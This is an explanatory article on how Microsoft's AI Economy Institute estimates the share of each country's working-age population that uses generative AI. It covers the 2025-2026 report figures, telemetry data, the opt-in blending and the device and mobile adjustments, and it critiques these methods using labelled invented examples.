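# How Microsoft estimates the share of each country's population that uses generative AI

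## The January 2026 report and its main figures

Since late 2025 Microsoft has published estimates of how many people in each country use generative AI, which is software that produces text, pictures or computer code on request. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot. The second report in the series, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), came out on 8 January 2026. In it Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. An appendix lists figures for 147 economies, from 64.0% in the United Arab Emirates down to 5.1% in Cambodia.

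Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which the company called its "flagship think tank" when it announced the first *AI Diffusion Report*, publishes the reports, and its AI for Good Lab supplies the data. The lab's researchers explained their method two months before the January report in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They named the measure AI User Share and defined it as the share of a country's working-age population that actively uses AI tools. Microsoft's reports mostly call the same number "AI diffusion".

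The lab wanted a figure it could use to compare countries, and its researchers thought nobody had one. Pew Research Center had asked Americans whether they used ChatGPT, but there were few similar surveys elsewhere. The consultancy McKinsey had counted companies that use AI, which is a poor guide to how many people use it. The World Bank had used website traffic, which covers only internet users and leaves out the roughly one-third of humanity without a reliable connection.

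Microsoft bases its estimates on telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker. Windows computers and tablets send these records unless the user opts out, and the records show whether somebody visited ChatGPT or another AI site. Microsoft calculates the share of these Windows users who use AI, then estimates the share for everybody aged 15 to 64 by adjusting for how common computers are in each country and how much people there go online by phone instead. Microsoft does not ask anyone whether they use AI, so Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), a web page that republishes the January figures, labels them "modeled estimates, not survey data".

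Microsoft also makes money when people use AI. An Associated Press story on the report, published by ClickOrlando as *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, noted that the company has a "vested interest" in AI adoption because its business and much of the stock market are staked on AI tools spreading and becoming profitable. Juan Lavista Ferres, the lab's chief data scientist and a co-author of the technical paper, answered that the lab looks at the subject more broadly. The vested interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it does make it more awkward that outsiders can't rerun the calculation. Microsoft offers the country estimates for download, but the Windows records behind them are proprietary. The January report gives a general caveat, "No single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception," and a couple of sentences later Microsoft describes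 AI User Share as the strongest cross-country measure available today.

### Results for the second half of 2025

| Economy | Rank | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Singapore | 2 | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| South Korea | 18 | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| United States | 24 | 26.3% | 28.3% |
| China | 61 | 15.4% | 16.3% |
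| India | 64 | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Cambodia | 147 | 4.6% | 5.1% |

The UAE and Singapore lead by a wide margin, and Norway is third with an AI User Share of 46.4%. Eighteen economies are above 30% and 55 are below 10%. Gabon, in the middle of the list, has 13.4%. China's figure equals the world's, but it is one of the less reliable estimates because Microsoft has limited data there. The report's account of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek relies on the same data. AI User Share rose almost everywhere, and fell only in Jamaica and Ukraine, by 0.1 percentage points each.

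A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. South Korea's share rose from 25.9% to 30.7%, a gain of 4.8 points, or a relative increase of about 19%. Microsoft prints the gain in its tables as "4.80%", which is easy to mistake for relative growth. The two measures can also rank countries differently. The United States gained about two points and Cambodia only half a point, but Cambodia's share grew faster in relative terms, by about 11% compared with 8%.

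South Korea had the largest gain of any economy. Microsoft gives three reasons: government policy, AI models that had become much better at Korean, and a craze for ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The timing fits only partly. The share jumped in the second half of 2025, but the craze dates from April. GPT-4o, which Microsoft describes as the turning point for Korean speakers, also came earlier. OpenAI released it in May 2024, although Microsoft's report says it reached all users only in April 2025. GPT-5 did come out within that half-year, in August. Microsoft says many people who came for the pictures stayed on, which is plausible, but the report has no test that separates the three causes.

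The United States leads in building AI models and data centres but fell from 23rd to 24th place in AI use. Microsoft argues from this that leadership in the technology does not by itself bring wide adoption. The American share supports this better than the change in rank does, since 28.3% is well below the 38.9% that Microsoft estimates for the United Kingdom. The change in rank means very little, because only South Korea overtook the United States, and the countries in places 20 to 24 (Denmark, Germany, Poland, Taiwan and the United States) all lie within 0.4 percentage points of one another.

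### Working-age people and all people

Microsoft's January report is inconsistent about which population its percentages cover. Microsoft writes in the summary that "roughly one in six people worldwide" use generative AI, and later that adoption reached 16.3% of "the world's population". But the report's figures for regions and leading countries are shares of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). The Associated Press story on ClickOrlando repeated "the world's population", and the phrase remains in the web version of the report, which Microsoft last edited on 6 August 2026.

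AI User Share should be read as a share of the working-age population. Misra and colleagues divide their estimate of a country's computers and tablets by its population aged 15 to 64, and they multiply AI User Share by that same population to get the number of AI users. Microsoft's definition in the next issue, from May 2026, states this age range.

The researchers chose this group for several reasons. Statistical agencies commonly define working age as 15 to 64, so using the same range makes comparison easier. The telemetry comes from PCs and tablets, which people mostly use for work and which are less common among children and older people. Few older people seemed to use AI; in a Pew survey the paper cites, only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. The researchers write that including everyone would dilute the measure with groups less relevant to the question. Limiting the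 age range is reasonable for a study of the workforce, but it produces a higher percentage than counting the whole population would.

How much higher is simple to work out. About 65% of the world's people are between 15 and 64; roughly a quarter are younger and a tenth are older. Treating Microsoft's 147 economies as the whole world, the working-age users come to

0.163 × 0.65 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6% of all people. That is between one person in nine and one in ten. With a world population of about 8.2 billion it means some 870 million users, whereas one in six would be nearly 1.4 billion.

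The 10.6% figure excludes users under 15 or over 64, so the share of all people who use AI should be somewhat higher, if Microsoft's estimate is otherwise correct. But "one in six" would be right only if pensioners and children, including infants, used AI at the same rate as everyone else. If they used it at half the rate, the total would be about 13%. The paper leaves out older people on the grounds that few of them use AI, which is also a reason not to apply the working-age rate to them. The correction is largest in countries where nearly half the population is under 15, and smaller in places like the UAE, where migrant workers make up much of the population.

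The same mix-up may explain another prominent number. Microsoft wrote in *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), its announcement of the first report, that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years. Fifteen percent of the world's 8.2 billion people is about 1.2 billion, while 15% of the working-age population is about 800 million. The match could be a coincidence. The announcement doesn't show how Microsoft derived the figure, and the number of people who have ever tried AI should be higher than the number who used it in one half-year.

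### The series from November 2025 to September 2026

The technical paper is dated 4 November 2025, and the first AI Diffusion Report followed that month. The first report was broader than later ones because it covered not only AI use but also, in separate indices, the countries that build leading models and those that have the infrastructure to run them. Microsoft followed the January issue with *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), introduced in a blog post on 7 May, and then with an issue on 21 September that had figures for the second quarter of 2026.

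| Issue | Period | World | UAE | Singapore | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% | 26.3% (23rd) |
| January 2026 | Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 64.0% | 60.9% | 30.7% | 28.3% (24th) |
| May 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 70.1% | 63.4% | 37.1% | 31.3% (21st) |
| September 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 40.6% | 33.0% (21st) |

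Microsoft switched from half-years to quarters with the May issue, so the steps between rows do not cover equal stretches of time.

Press accounts of the September issue give different figures for the UAE. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reports 70.1% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 reports 73.3% in a story of 28 September 2026, as does the headline of an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (البيان), *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

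The higher figure, 73.3%, is almost certainly correct. Microsoft had reported 70.1% for the first quarter, so the Chinese article probably repeated the old number. In *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Jassem (2026) described the Emirates as pulling further ahead of Singapore, which is possible only with the higher figure. The UAE led Singapore by 6.7 points in the first quarter. With Singapore now at 64.3%, the lead would be 9.0 points if the UAE were at 73.3%, but only 5.8 if it were still at 70.1%. The higher figure is also compatible with both the Chinese and the Thai accounts, in which South Korea had the largest gain of the quarter, since South Korea gained 3.5 points and the UAE would have gained 3.2.

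The estimated share of working-age Americans who use AI rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points in a quarter when the world share gained 1.0. In relative terms, both grew at about the same pace, between 5% and 6%. The headline in the trade publication MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), is misleading because only the country's rank stalled, at 21st.

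## What Microsoft's data records as AI use

The first number in Microsoft's calculation is the share of a country's Microsoft users who use AI. Misra and colleagues later multiply this share to adjust for computers and phones, so any error in it carries through to the result. If Microsoft's records miss a tenth of the people who use AI on Windows computers, the final AI User Share will be roughly a tenth too low.

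Microsoft wrote in its November 2025 report that it analyzes telemetry from over a billion Windows devices, a figure that also appears in THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). With a sample this large, chance variation hardly affects the estimate for a large country. The estimate depends much more on which people are in the sample and what Microsoft counts as using AI.

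The researchers do not name the Microsoft program that records visits to AI sites, though they write that the telemetry lets them identify these visits "with high precision". If Windows records visits to ChatGPT in any web browser, the sample covers nearly everyone with a Windows computer who shares data. If only Microsoft's browser, Edge, records them, the sample is narrower, since most people with a Windows computer browse with Google's Chrome. One remark in the technical paper fits Edge a little better. The researchers explain that some people rarely use "the product" because they do most of their browsing or other work "in another product", which would be an odd way to describe Windows users. But this is a guess based on their wording.

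### The 19 sites and apps

An appendix to the paper lists the services whose visitors Microsoft counts.

| Type | Services |
|---|---|
| General chatbots from the United States and Europe | ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini, Grok, Meta.ai, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral.ai |
| Search engine with AI-written answers | Perplexity |
| Chinese chatbots and assistants | DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot, Tongyi Qianwen, Xiaowei |
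| Russian chatbots and assistants | Alice, GigaChat, NanoSemantics AI Assistant |
| South Korean chatbot | CLOVA X |
| Tools for one purpose | Character.ai (conversations with invented characters), Khanmigo.ai (tutoring), Midjourney (pictures) |

Nearly all of these are chatbots. Midjourney is the only image generator, and the list has no tool made specifically for music, video or programming. It also lacks some of the most popular Chinese assistants, such as ByteDance's Doubao.

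Because Microsoft counts people rather than visits, leaving a service off the list lowers the estimate only by the number of people who use that service and none of the 19 listed ones. Someone who makes songs with an unlisted music generator but also asks ChatGPT for help with emails still counts as an AI user. The group missed is probably small, except in countries where an unlisted local service leads the market.

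The list may also become outdated. Microsoft published it in November 2025 and, in the May 2026 issue, still referred readers to the same paper for its method without mentioning any additions. If people move to newer services, the estimates will gradually fall behind actual use. If Microsoft adds those services without announcing it, some of the growth reported in the next issue will come from the longer list.

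The researchers don't say how many visits make somebody a user. Our World in Data tells its readers that a single visit is enough. That is probably right, though it is an inference from the January report, where Microsoft counts people who "have used a generative AI product during the reported period" and sets no minimum. In the technical paper, the researchers describe the same people as "actively using" AI, which sounds like more than one visit in six months, but they give no minimum number of days, visits or messages.

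It is also unclear whether visitors have to use the AI to be counted. A person who opens a ChatGPT conversation that a friend has shared, reads it and leaves has visited the site without generating any text. The appendix covers apps as well as sites, so opening the Copilot app may also count as a visit. If so, Microsoft's statistics probably include some people who only opened Copilot by accident, which is easy to do because it is built into Windows.

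A "user" in Microsoft's records could be an account or a device, and neither always corresponds to one person. If three adults share a computer and a login, a single homework question to ChatGPT could cause the whole household to be recorded as one AI user. Someone with a work laptop and a home PC might appear twice, once as an AI user and once as a non-user. Sharing is probably more common where computers are scarce, so it could raise the recorded share of AI users in poorer countries relative to richer ones. The researchers do not discuss this.

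### The 90-minute filter

Many people in the telemetry use the Microsoft product only a few times a month. Misra and colleagues exclude them by keeping only users with at least 90 minutes of usage time in a month, or about three minutes a day. The paper doesn't specify what a person has to be doing for those 90 minutes, and readers have understood the rule in two ways.

In an article criticizing the January report, the blog AIport takes the 90-minute rule to mean 90 minutes a month on the tracked AI services. That would exclude people who only try a chatbot now and then, and AIport objects that such occasional use is often the first sign of AI spreading in a new market. Our World in Data instead takes the 90 minutes to cover all the activity that Microsoft observes, whatever the person is doing.

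Our World in Data is right. The researchers say some people have so little usage time because they seldom go online or mostly use another device or product, which are reasons for rarely using a particular computer or program. The researchers also want to remove people "who could skew our AI usage numbers downward". A minimum time on AI sites would instead lower the share, because it would count occasional AI users as non-users.

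AIport's reading also can't be right, because it would make the share 100% in every country. Microsoft uses the 90-minute rule to decide whom to include in the analysis. If those minutes had to be spent on ChatGPT or a similar service, everyone included would be an AI user.

A later paper by the same team, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes clear that the 90 minutes and the AI use are separate conditions. The paper, which gives estimates for American counties, defines "stable" users as people with at least 90 minutes of usage time in a month, then calculates the share of stable Microsoft users who engage with major AI services.

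An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on the reading. Suppose 1,000 people in a country share their data. 700 of them use their computers regularly, and 210 of those regular users visit an AI site. The other 300 rarely use their computers, and 15 of them visit an AI site.

- Without any filter, the AI share is 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%.
- With Microsoft's filter, it is 210 out of 700, or 30%.
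- If only 70 people spent 90 minutes on AI services, and Microsoft counted only them, it would be 70 out of 1,000, or 7%.

The filter raises the AI share, and the serious objection is that it may raise it too much. Dropping light users makes sense for someone who opens an old laptop twice a month and does everything else on another machine, because that person may use ChatGPT every day without the laptop's records showing it. It makes less sense for someone who seldom goes online at all. That person probably doesn't use AI, and leaving them out overstates the country's AI use. The researchers mention both kinds of people but do not describe any way of telling them apart.

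Microsoft may add back the people it drops here when it estimates how many computers a country has. For that estimate, it counts the Windows devices that are active in a month, and the researchers mention no 90-minute minimum. If there is none, Microsoft applies the AI share of regular users to computers that people hardly use. In the example, it would apply 30% to all 1,000 people and get 300 AI users, although the records show only 225. Some of the additional 75 may use AI on other devices, but the calculation doesn't establish how many.

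Misra and colleagues give a somewhat different reason for the rule in the county paper, saying that it removes "transient or bot traffic". The two reasons are compatible, since an automated program that loads a few pages and disappears also counts as a user who never visits ChatGPT. The researchers don't report in either paper how many users they drop or what the AI share would be with a cutoff of 30 or 300 minutes. Microsoft could easily test other cutoffs to see whether the choice of 90 minutes matters much.

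### Countries where few people share data

Many Windows users do not bother to opt out of sharing data, as Lavista Ferres explained in Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Most users share their data in many countries, but the vast majority refuse in some, "particularly in parts of Europe".

Misra and colleagues do not trust the figures from such countries on their own. They blend them with the global average, and the fewer people share data, the more weight the global average gets:

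adjusted share = global average × (1 − a/A) + country share × a/A

Here a is the share of the country's Windows users who let Microsoft collect the data (its opt-in rate), and A is the global average opt-in rate. "Country share" is the percentage of Microsoft users in the country's data who use AI, and "global average" is the same percentage for the world. The researchers use the formula only where a is no higher than A. Elsewhere, they assume the sample is representative enough and leave the country's share unchanged.

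Take a country where 20% of users share their data, against a global average of 50%. In the data, 40% of this country's users use AI, compared with 20% worldwide. Then a/A is 0.4, and the adjusted share is

20% × 0.6 + 40% × 0.4 = 12% + 16% = 28%

The country's AI share among Microsoft users drops from 40% to 28% before any adjustment for computers or phones. With the same global averages, the formula has these effects on other countries:

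| AI share in the country's own data | Opt-in rate 50% or more | Opt-in rate 20% | Opt-in rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 19% |

These numbers are invented because Microsoft publishes neither the opt-in rates nor the shares before blending. Whatever the real numbers are, blending lowers the estimates for countries with unusually high AI use and raises them for countries with unusually low use. At an opt-in rate of 5%, a country where 40% of the sampled users use AI gets almost the same estimate as one where 10% do.

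The blending "flattens regional differences", as AIport complains, but it "undercounts actual adoption" only in countries above the global average. It overstates AI use in countries below that average. Microsoft published AI User Shares of 45.3% for Norway and 15.3% for Romania for the first half of 2025. If few people share data in both countries, the real gap could be even wider than those 30 points. Norway's high rank after the correction means either that many Norwegians share their data or that those who do adopt AI at an exceptionally high rate.

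Blending also affects measured growth. With a/A at 0.4, as in the worked case, a five-point rise in a country's own data adds only two points to its adjusted share. A two-point rise in the global average adds 1.2 points even if nothing has changed in the country. An increase in the opt-in rate from 20% to 25% would raise the adjusted share from 28% to 30% even with no new AI users.

This could make European countries seem to move together more than they do. Denmark, Germany and Poland all gained 2.5 points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and heavy blending would tend to produce such similar gains. But New Zealand and Singapore also gained 2.5 points, so the match among the European countries may well be a coincidence, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell without the opt-in rates.

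The researchers say the correction stabilizes estimates where data are sparse and guards against samples that are "noisy or unrepresentative". Its averaging reduces noise but doesn't fix unrepresentative samples. Noise is rarely the problem in a large European country. If a country has 40 million Windows users and only 5% share their data, Microsoft still has a sample of two million people.

A more likely problem is that people who share their data differ from people who don't. Those who refuse may distrust technology companies and avoid chatbots for the same reason, or they may be technically skilled people who change their privacy settings and also use AI a lot. Blending with the global average corrects neither bias, so it improves the estimate only by luck. In the worked case, the share is 40% in the country's data and 28% after the adjustment. If the true share is 30%, the adjustment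 cuts the error from 10 percentage points to 2, but if the true share is 50%, it raises the error from 10 points to 22.

The global average is also a strange choice for blending. Germans who refuse to share their data are presumably more like other Germans, or like Austrians and the Dutch, than like the average Windows user worldwide. For American counties, Misra and colleagues use a better model, which combines a county's own data with data from its neighbors and its state, and with a prediction based on its age mix and how urban or rural it is. The more users a county has in the sample, the more weight its own data gets. The estimate for a large county such as Maricopa in Arizona is based mostly on its own data, while the estimate for a tiny rural county comes almost entirely from the other sources. A similar model for Europe would not remove the bias from people opting out, but it would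 replace the missing information with data from similar places.

The team acknowledges this bias in the county paper, which lists "opt-out behavior" among the reasons Microsoft's users may differ from the general population. A bigger sample would not solve the problem, because people who chose to share their data can differ from those who did not, however many are sampled. The American sample already includes at least 16 million people, since the county paper mentions 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 stable users each.

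### Phones, Macs and Chromebooks

Some AI use is missing from Microsoft's records in every country, no matter how many people share their data. The largest part of it is probably on phones. Someone who owns a Windows laptop but uses ChatGPT only through the phone app is counted as a non-user in the first percentage.

Microsoft tries to correct for this later with a mobile factor based on each country's ratio of phone to desktop web traffic. The correction works only if people divide their AI use between phones and computers the same way they divide the rest of their time online. Misra and colleagues admit this is hard to check. They suggest that future versions could use data from firms that measure phone apps directly, such as Sensor Tower.

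Apple's Macs and Google's Chromebooks are missing too, because they don't run Windows. THE Journal notes that Microsoft adjusts for this. Microsoft uses the market share of Windows to estimate how many PCs and tablets of all kinds a country has, then assumes that owners of non-Windows devices use AI as often as Windows users do. Macs cost more than most Windows computers and are popular with designers and programmers, so Mac owners may well use AI more. Many Chromebooks belong to schools, where use could be higher or lower depending on the school's rules. The error from this assumption should be largest in countries such as the United States, where Macs and Chromebooks are common.

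These are the two adjustments readers usually hear about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, notes under Microsoft's figures that they come largely from Windows users and are adjusted for computer ownership and phone use. The note is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that Microsoft has accounted for everything its Windows data lack.

### AI inside other software

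The later steps cannot recover AI use inside programs and websites missing from the list. Microsoft scales up by numbers of devices and by web traffic, and neither shows who uses an AI assistant in a messaging app or a word processor. These omissions lower the estimate, while the 90-minute filter raises it. The size of their effect depends on how many people use AI only in these ways.

Search engines are the most widespread case. Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its ordinary results, and people read them without visiting Gemini. Google's search engine is not among the 19 services, so reading the summaries presumably doesn't count as AI use. Excluding it seems sensible for this measure, because many of these readers did not ask for an AI answer and may not notice that they got one. Counting them would also make almost everyone who uses a search engine an AI user.

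Leaving out messaging apps is harder to defend, because people using them ask the AI questions on purpose. Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, but Microsoft tracks only the separate Meta.ai site. AIport's best argument is that people in much of the world reach AI through messengers, browsers and all-purpose apps, so a count of visits to chatbot sites misses them. Its examples are mainly Chinese and Russian, but the point applies equally to countries like India and Brazil, where WhatsApp is part of daily life. Somebody there who talks to an assistant in WhatsApp may never have a reason to open ChatGPT. Microsoft probably misses more people this way than through any other kind of use it can't recover.

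Office software accounts for fewer of the AI users missing from Microsoft's data. Microsoft sells an assistant called Microsoft 365 Copilot that works inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. The technical paper lists "Microsoft Copilot" as one service, and it is not clear whether that includes Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that it had sold 15 million paid seats among its 450 million commercial subscribers (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's world figure of 16.3% implies roughly 870 million working-age AI users. Even if every paid seat had an active user who never visited a tracked site, counting them all would add less than 2% to that total and raise the world figure by about 0.3 percentage points. Microsoft also said that "multiples more" office subscribers used the simpler Copilot Chat without a paid seat. Counting them could make a bigger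 difference, unless Microsoft already counts them as Copilot users or they also use ChatGPT.

Microsoft's list leaves out Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot, which can write and test software with little human help. Microsoft therefore misses a great deal of AI use but few AI users. It covers these coding tools separately in the May 2026 issue, with data from GitHub, the site it owns where programmers store and share code. Programmers uploaded changes there 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. Completed code contributions associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

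None of that growth enters AI User Share directly. The United States had about 2.2 million software developers in 2025, or roughly 1% of its working-age population, and most of them surely use a chatbot too. Adding the coding tools would therefore hardly change the American figure. The omission matters to anyone who uses AI User Share to measure how much AI a country uses. A programmer who runs several agents all day counts as one user, the same as someone who asked ChatGPT for a single recipe.

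Companies also build their own tools by connecting their software directly to an AI model through an API. A bank might forbid public chatbots and give its staff an internal one that runs on the same model as ChatGPT. The staff could use it every day without Microsoft recording a visit to a tracked site. AIport argues that such corporate, industrial and public-sector systems are often where AI has its largest economic effect. Many of the employees who use these systems probably also use a chatbot at home, and Microsoft still counts them if their home computer is in its sample. It misses those who use AI only through their employer's system.

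People can also download a model and run it on their own computer without visiting any website. This takes a fairly powerful machine and some technical skill, and the people who do it have very likely tried ChatGPT or DeepSeek too, so they make almost no difference to a count of users.

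## From Windows users to a whole population

The share of Windows users who visit AI sites does not yet describe a country. Many people have no computer, and many who have one use AI mostly on their phone. Misra and colleagues summarize how they get from Windows users to everyone of working age as a multiplication:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of the population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

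This summary leaves out that "desktop" covers tablets as well as PCs, that the second number isn't really the share of people who have such a device, and that the researchers estimate phone users separately before combining them with computer users. An invented country can illustrate the full calculation. It has 20 million working-age people, and the share of its Microsoft users who use AI is 25%, after any blending for a low opt-in rate.

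### The calculation step by step

1. Microsoft counts the Windows devices that are active in a month and divides by Windows' market share to estimate the number of PCs and tablets of all kinds. The market share comes from StatCounter, a company that measures web traffic. With 6.4 million active Windows devices and a market share of 80%, the country has 8 million PCs and tablets. That is 0.4 per working-age person, the country's device ratio R.

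2. Microsoft converts R into a device factor by comparing it with the ratios of other countries:

   device factor = 0.9 × (R − lowest R) / (90th percentile of R − lowest R) + 0.1

The 90th percentile is the value that nine out of ten countries fall below. If that value is 0.9 and the lowest ratio is 0.02, the device factor is 0.9 × 0.38 / 0.88 + 0.1, or about 0.49.

3. Multiplying the AI share of Microsoft users by the device factor gives the desktop share D, the percentage of working-age people who use AI on a PC or tablet. Here D is 25% × 0.49, or 12.2%.

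4. Multiplying D by the mobile factor, the ratio of phone to desktop web traffic, gives the phone share M. With a mobile factor of 1.2, M is 14.7%.

5. Some people use AI on both kinds of device, so Microsoft subtracts an estimate of their number:

   AI User Share = D + M − D × M

   This comes to 12.2% + 14.7% − 1.8% = 25.1%, or about 5 million people.

(The percentages here and below come from unrounded numbers.)

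The result happens to be almost the same as the initial 25% because the device factor roughly halved the share and the phone step roughly doubled it again. In a country with fewer computers or more phone traffic, the two steps would not cancel out.

Using the traffic ratio of 1.2 as the "mobile scaling factor" in the three-part summary gives 14.7%, which is the phone share alone. The summary is correct only if the factor means the final share divided by the desktop share, or about 2.05 here.

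### What the device factor measures

The device ratio counts machines rather than people. Someone with a work laptop and a home tablet adds two devices, while an internet café computer that serves twenty people adds one. The count also includes children's and pensioners' computers, although Microsoft divides it only by the number of people aged 15 to 64.

Windows' market share is a share of page views, not devices. According to StatCounter's *Understanding Browser Usage Share Data*, the company counts page views rather than unique visitors, recording over 3 billion a month on more than a million websites. A computer that somebody uses all day therefore counts for more than one used for ten minutes. Suppose 80 of every 100 devices run Windows, but people view twice as many pages on each of the other 20. Windows then has 80 of every 120 page views, or 67%. Dividing the 80 Windows devices by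 67% gives 120 devices, although there are only 100. In the invented country, this error would raise R from 0.4 to 0.48 and AI User Share from 25.1% to 28.9%, assuming the figures for other countries were right.

Misra and colleagues rescale R because it can exceed 1 in countries where many people have several devices, and a share of the population can't. The rescaling keeps the number within bounds but doesn't turn it into a share of people. It shows where a country stands between the country with the fewest devices per person and those with the most:

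| Devices per working-age person | Device factor |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (lowest) | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 (90th percentile) | 1.00 |

In the last row, Microsoft would treat every working-age person as having a computer. But if the average owner has 1.5 devices, then at 0.9 devices per person only 60% of people own a device, and the desktop share would be too high by two thirds.

A country's device factor also depends on changes in other countries. If the 90th percentile rises from 0.9 to 1.2 because people in rich countries buy more tablets, the invented country's factor falls from 0.49 to 0.39 and its AI User Share from 25.1% to 20.3%, even though nobody there has stopped using AI or given up a computer. Microsoft could avoid this by fixing the two reference values at one year's levels. It may already do so, but the paper leaves this unclear.

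The researchers also leave unclear how they treat countries above the 90th percentile. They write of a "90th percentile cap", which suggests that these countries all get a factor of 1, but their printed equation has no cap. It would give a country with 1.3 devices per person a factor of 1.41. With the other inputs from the example, that country's AI User Share would be 47.5% with the cap and 62.6% without it, so the choice could matter a great deal for countries near the top of the list. Microsoft most likely applies the cap, since otherwise it could calculate more desktop AI users than there are people.

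The device factor can't fall below 0.1. Because the formula subtracts the lowest ratio, without the added 0.1 the country with that ratio would get a factor of zero and an estimate of no AI users. Misra and colleagues say the constant prevents "unrealistically low" estimates where people have very limited access to technology.

The size of the constant is a judgment, but it has a big effect in the poorest countries. With 0.02 devices per person, a factor of 0.1 is five times the device ratio. If 25% of Microsoft users there use AI and the mobile factor is 1.2, AI User Share comes to 5.4%, compared with 1.1% using the device ratio. Some increase is reasonable because people in poor countries often share computers, but Misra and colleagues do not derive the 0.1 from data on sharing. They could have justified 0.05 or 0.15 equally well, and either would have changed the estimated gap between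 rich and poor countries.

### The missing adjustment for internet access

Microsoft writes in the January report, and again in the May 2026 issue, that it adjusts the telemetry for differences in "OS and device-market share, internet penetration, and country population". In both, it refers readers to the technical paper for details. The paper's formula includes the operating system, devices and population, but not internet penetration (the percentage of people who use the internet).

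The paper uses internet access only to calculate a separate statistic, AI User Share among the connected population. Misra and colleagues divide AI User Share by the percentage of people who are online. In Zambia, for example, AI User Share was 11.7% in the first half of 2025 and about 34% of people were online, so the share among the connected population was also about 34%.

Microsoft probably didn't add an adjustment for internet penetration after the researchers finished the paper. The January report's figures for the first half of 2025 match the paper's, rounded to one decimal. If Microsoft had multiplied them by internet penetration, Zambia's share would have dropped from 11.7% to about 4%. Its share for the second half was 12.3%, so there was no such drop then either. If there is an adjustment for internet penetration, it must already be in the paper's numbers, and the paper's account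 of the method is incomplete.

Loose wording in the reports is the more likely explanation. Internet access already affects the estimate indirectly, because a computer that never goes online sends no telemetry and generates no page views for StatCounter to record. Multiplying by internet penetration as well would partly count the same lack of access twice. The formula may be better without the term, but readers of the reports should not assume that Microsoft corrects for internet access separately.

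The team does make such a correction for American counties. In the county paper, Misra and colleagues adjust for broadband use and for census data on computer and internet access. That paper is dated 27 May 2026, more than four months after the January report, so its method can't be the one Microsoft described there.

### From web traffic to phone users

In the phone step, Microsoft estimates how many people use AI on phones without observing any of them. Misra and colleagues assume that people divide their AI use between devices as they divide their other internet use. They also assume that people behave similarly enough on phones and computers, and that this similarity is stable over time.

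People may well divide their AI use between phones and computers differently from their web browsing. Much phone browsing is news, shopping and social media, while office workers and students often use chatbots for documents they are writing on a computer, which would make the traffic ratio too high for AI. But StatCounter counts web page views, and many people use ChatGPT through its phone app, which would make the ratio too low. The net error could go either way and could differ between countries.

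Even if AI use followed web use exactly, Microsoft's method could miscount phone users because it multiplies a number of people by a ratio of page views. Suppose ten people each view 50 pages on a computer and 60 on a phone. The ratio of phone to computer traffic is 1.2, so Microsoft would infer twelve phone users from the ten computer users, but there are only ten people. If nearly everyone has a phone but views few pages on it, the ratio understates the number of phone users.

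The assumption of similar behaviour is weakest where computers are rare. People who own a PC in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, and they are probably more likely to use AI. Most phone traffic in such a country comes from people who have no computer. Microsoft multiplies the desktop share by the traffic ratio, which assumes that these people have the same rate of AI use per page view as computer owners. This probably overstates AI use on phones, unless cheap phones and free chatbots have made AI just as popular among people without computers.

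These problems matter because the estimate depends heavily on the mobile factor. In Similarweb's *Mobile vs. Desktop vs. Tablet Traffic Market Share*, phones accounted for 67.9% of web traffic worldwide in December 2025, which is 2.1 times the traffic from computers and tablets combined. Microsoft's source for the ratio is StatCounter, whose figures may differ. If the invented country had a mobile factor of 2.1 instead of 1.2 and the same AI use on computers, its AI User Share would be 34.7% instead of 25.1%.

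If the country's own ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. The researchers derived this threshold from the worldwide distribution of desktop use, and they say it corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations above the global mean, or roughly the 90th percentile. The rule is meant for outliers, and some limit makes sense because an extreme ratio could come from a small or unusual sample of websites.

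However, replacing the ratio makes the AI User Share drop suddenly at the threshold. Suppose the regional average is 1.2, which puts the threshold at 2.16, and two neighbouring countries both have the desktop share from the example. The one with a ratio of 2.1 keeps it and has an AI User Share of 34.7%. The one with a ratio of 2.2 is given the average of 1.2, so its AI User Share is 25.1%, almost ten percentage points lower despite slightly more phone traffic. If Microsoft updates the ratios, the AI User Share of a country close to the threshold could also jump by that much from one report to the next. Capping high ratios at 2.16 would remove the jump.

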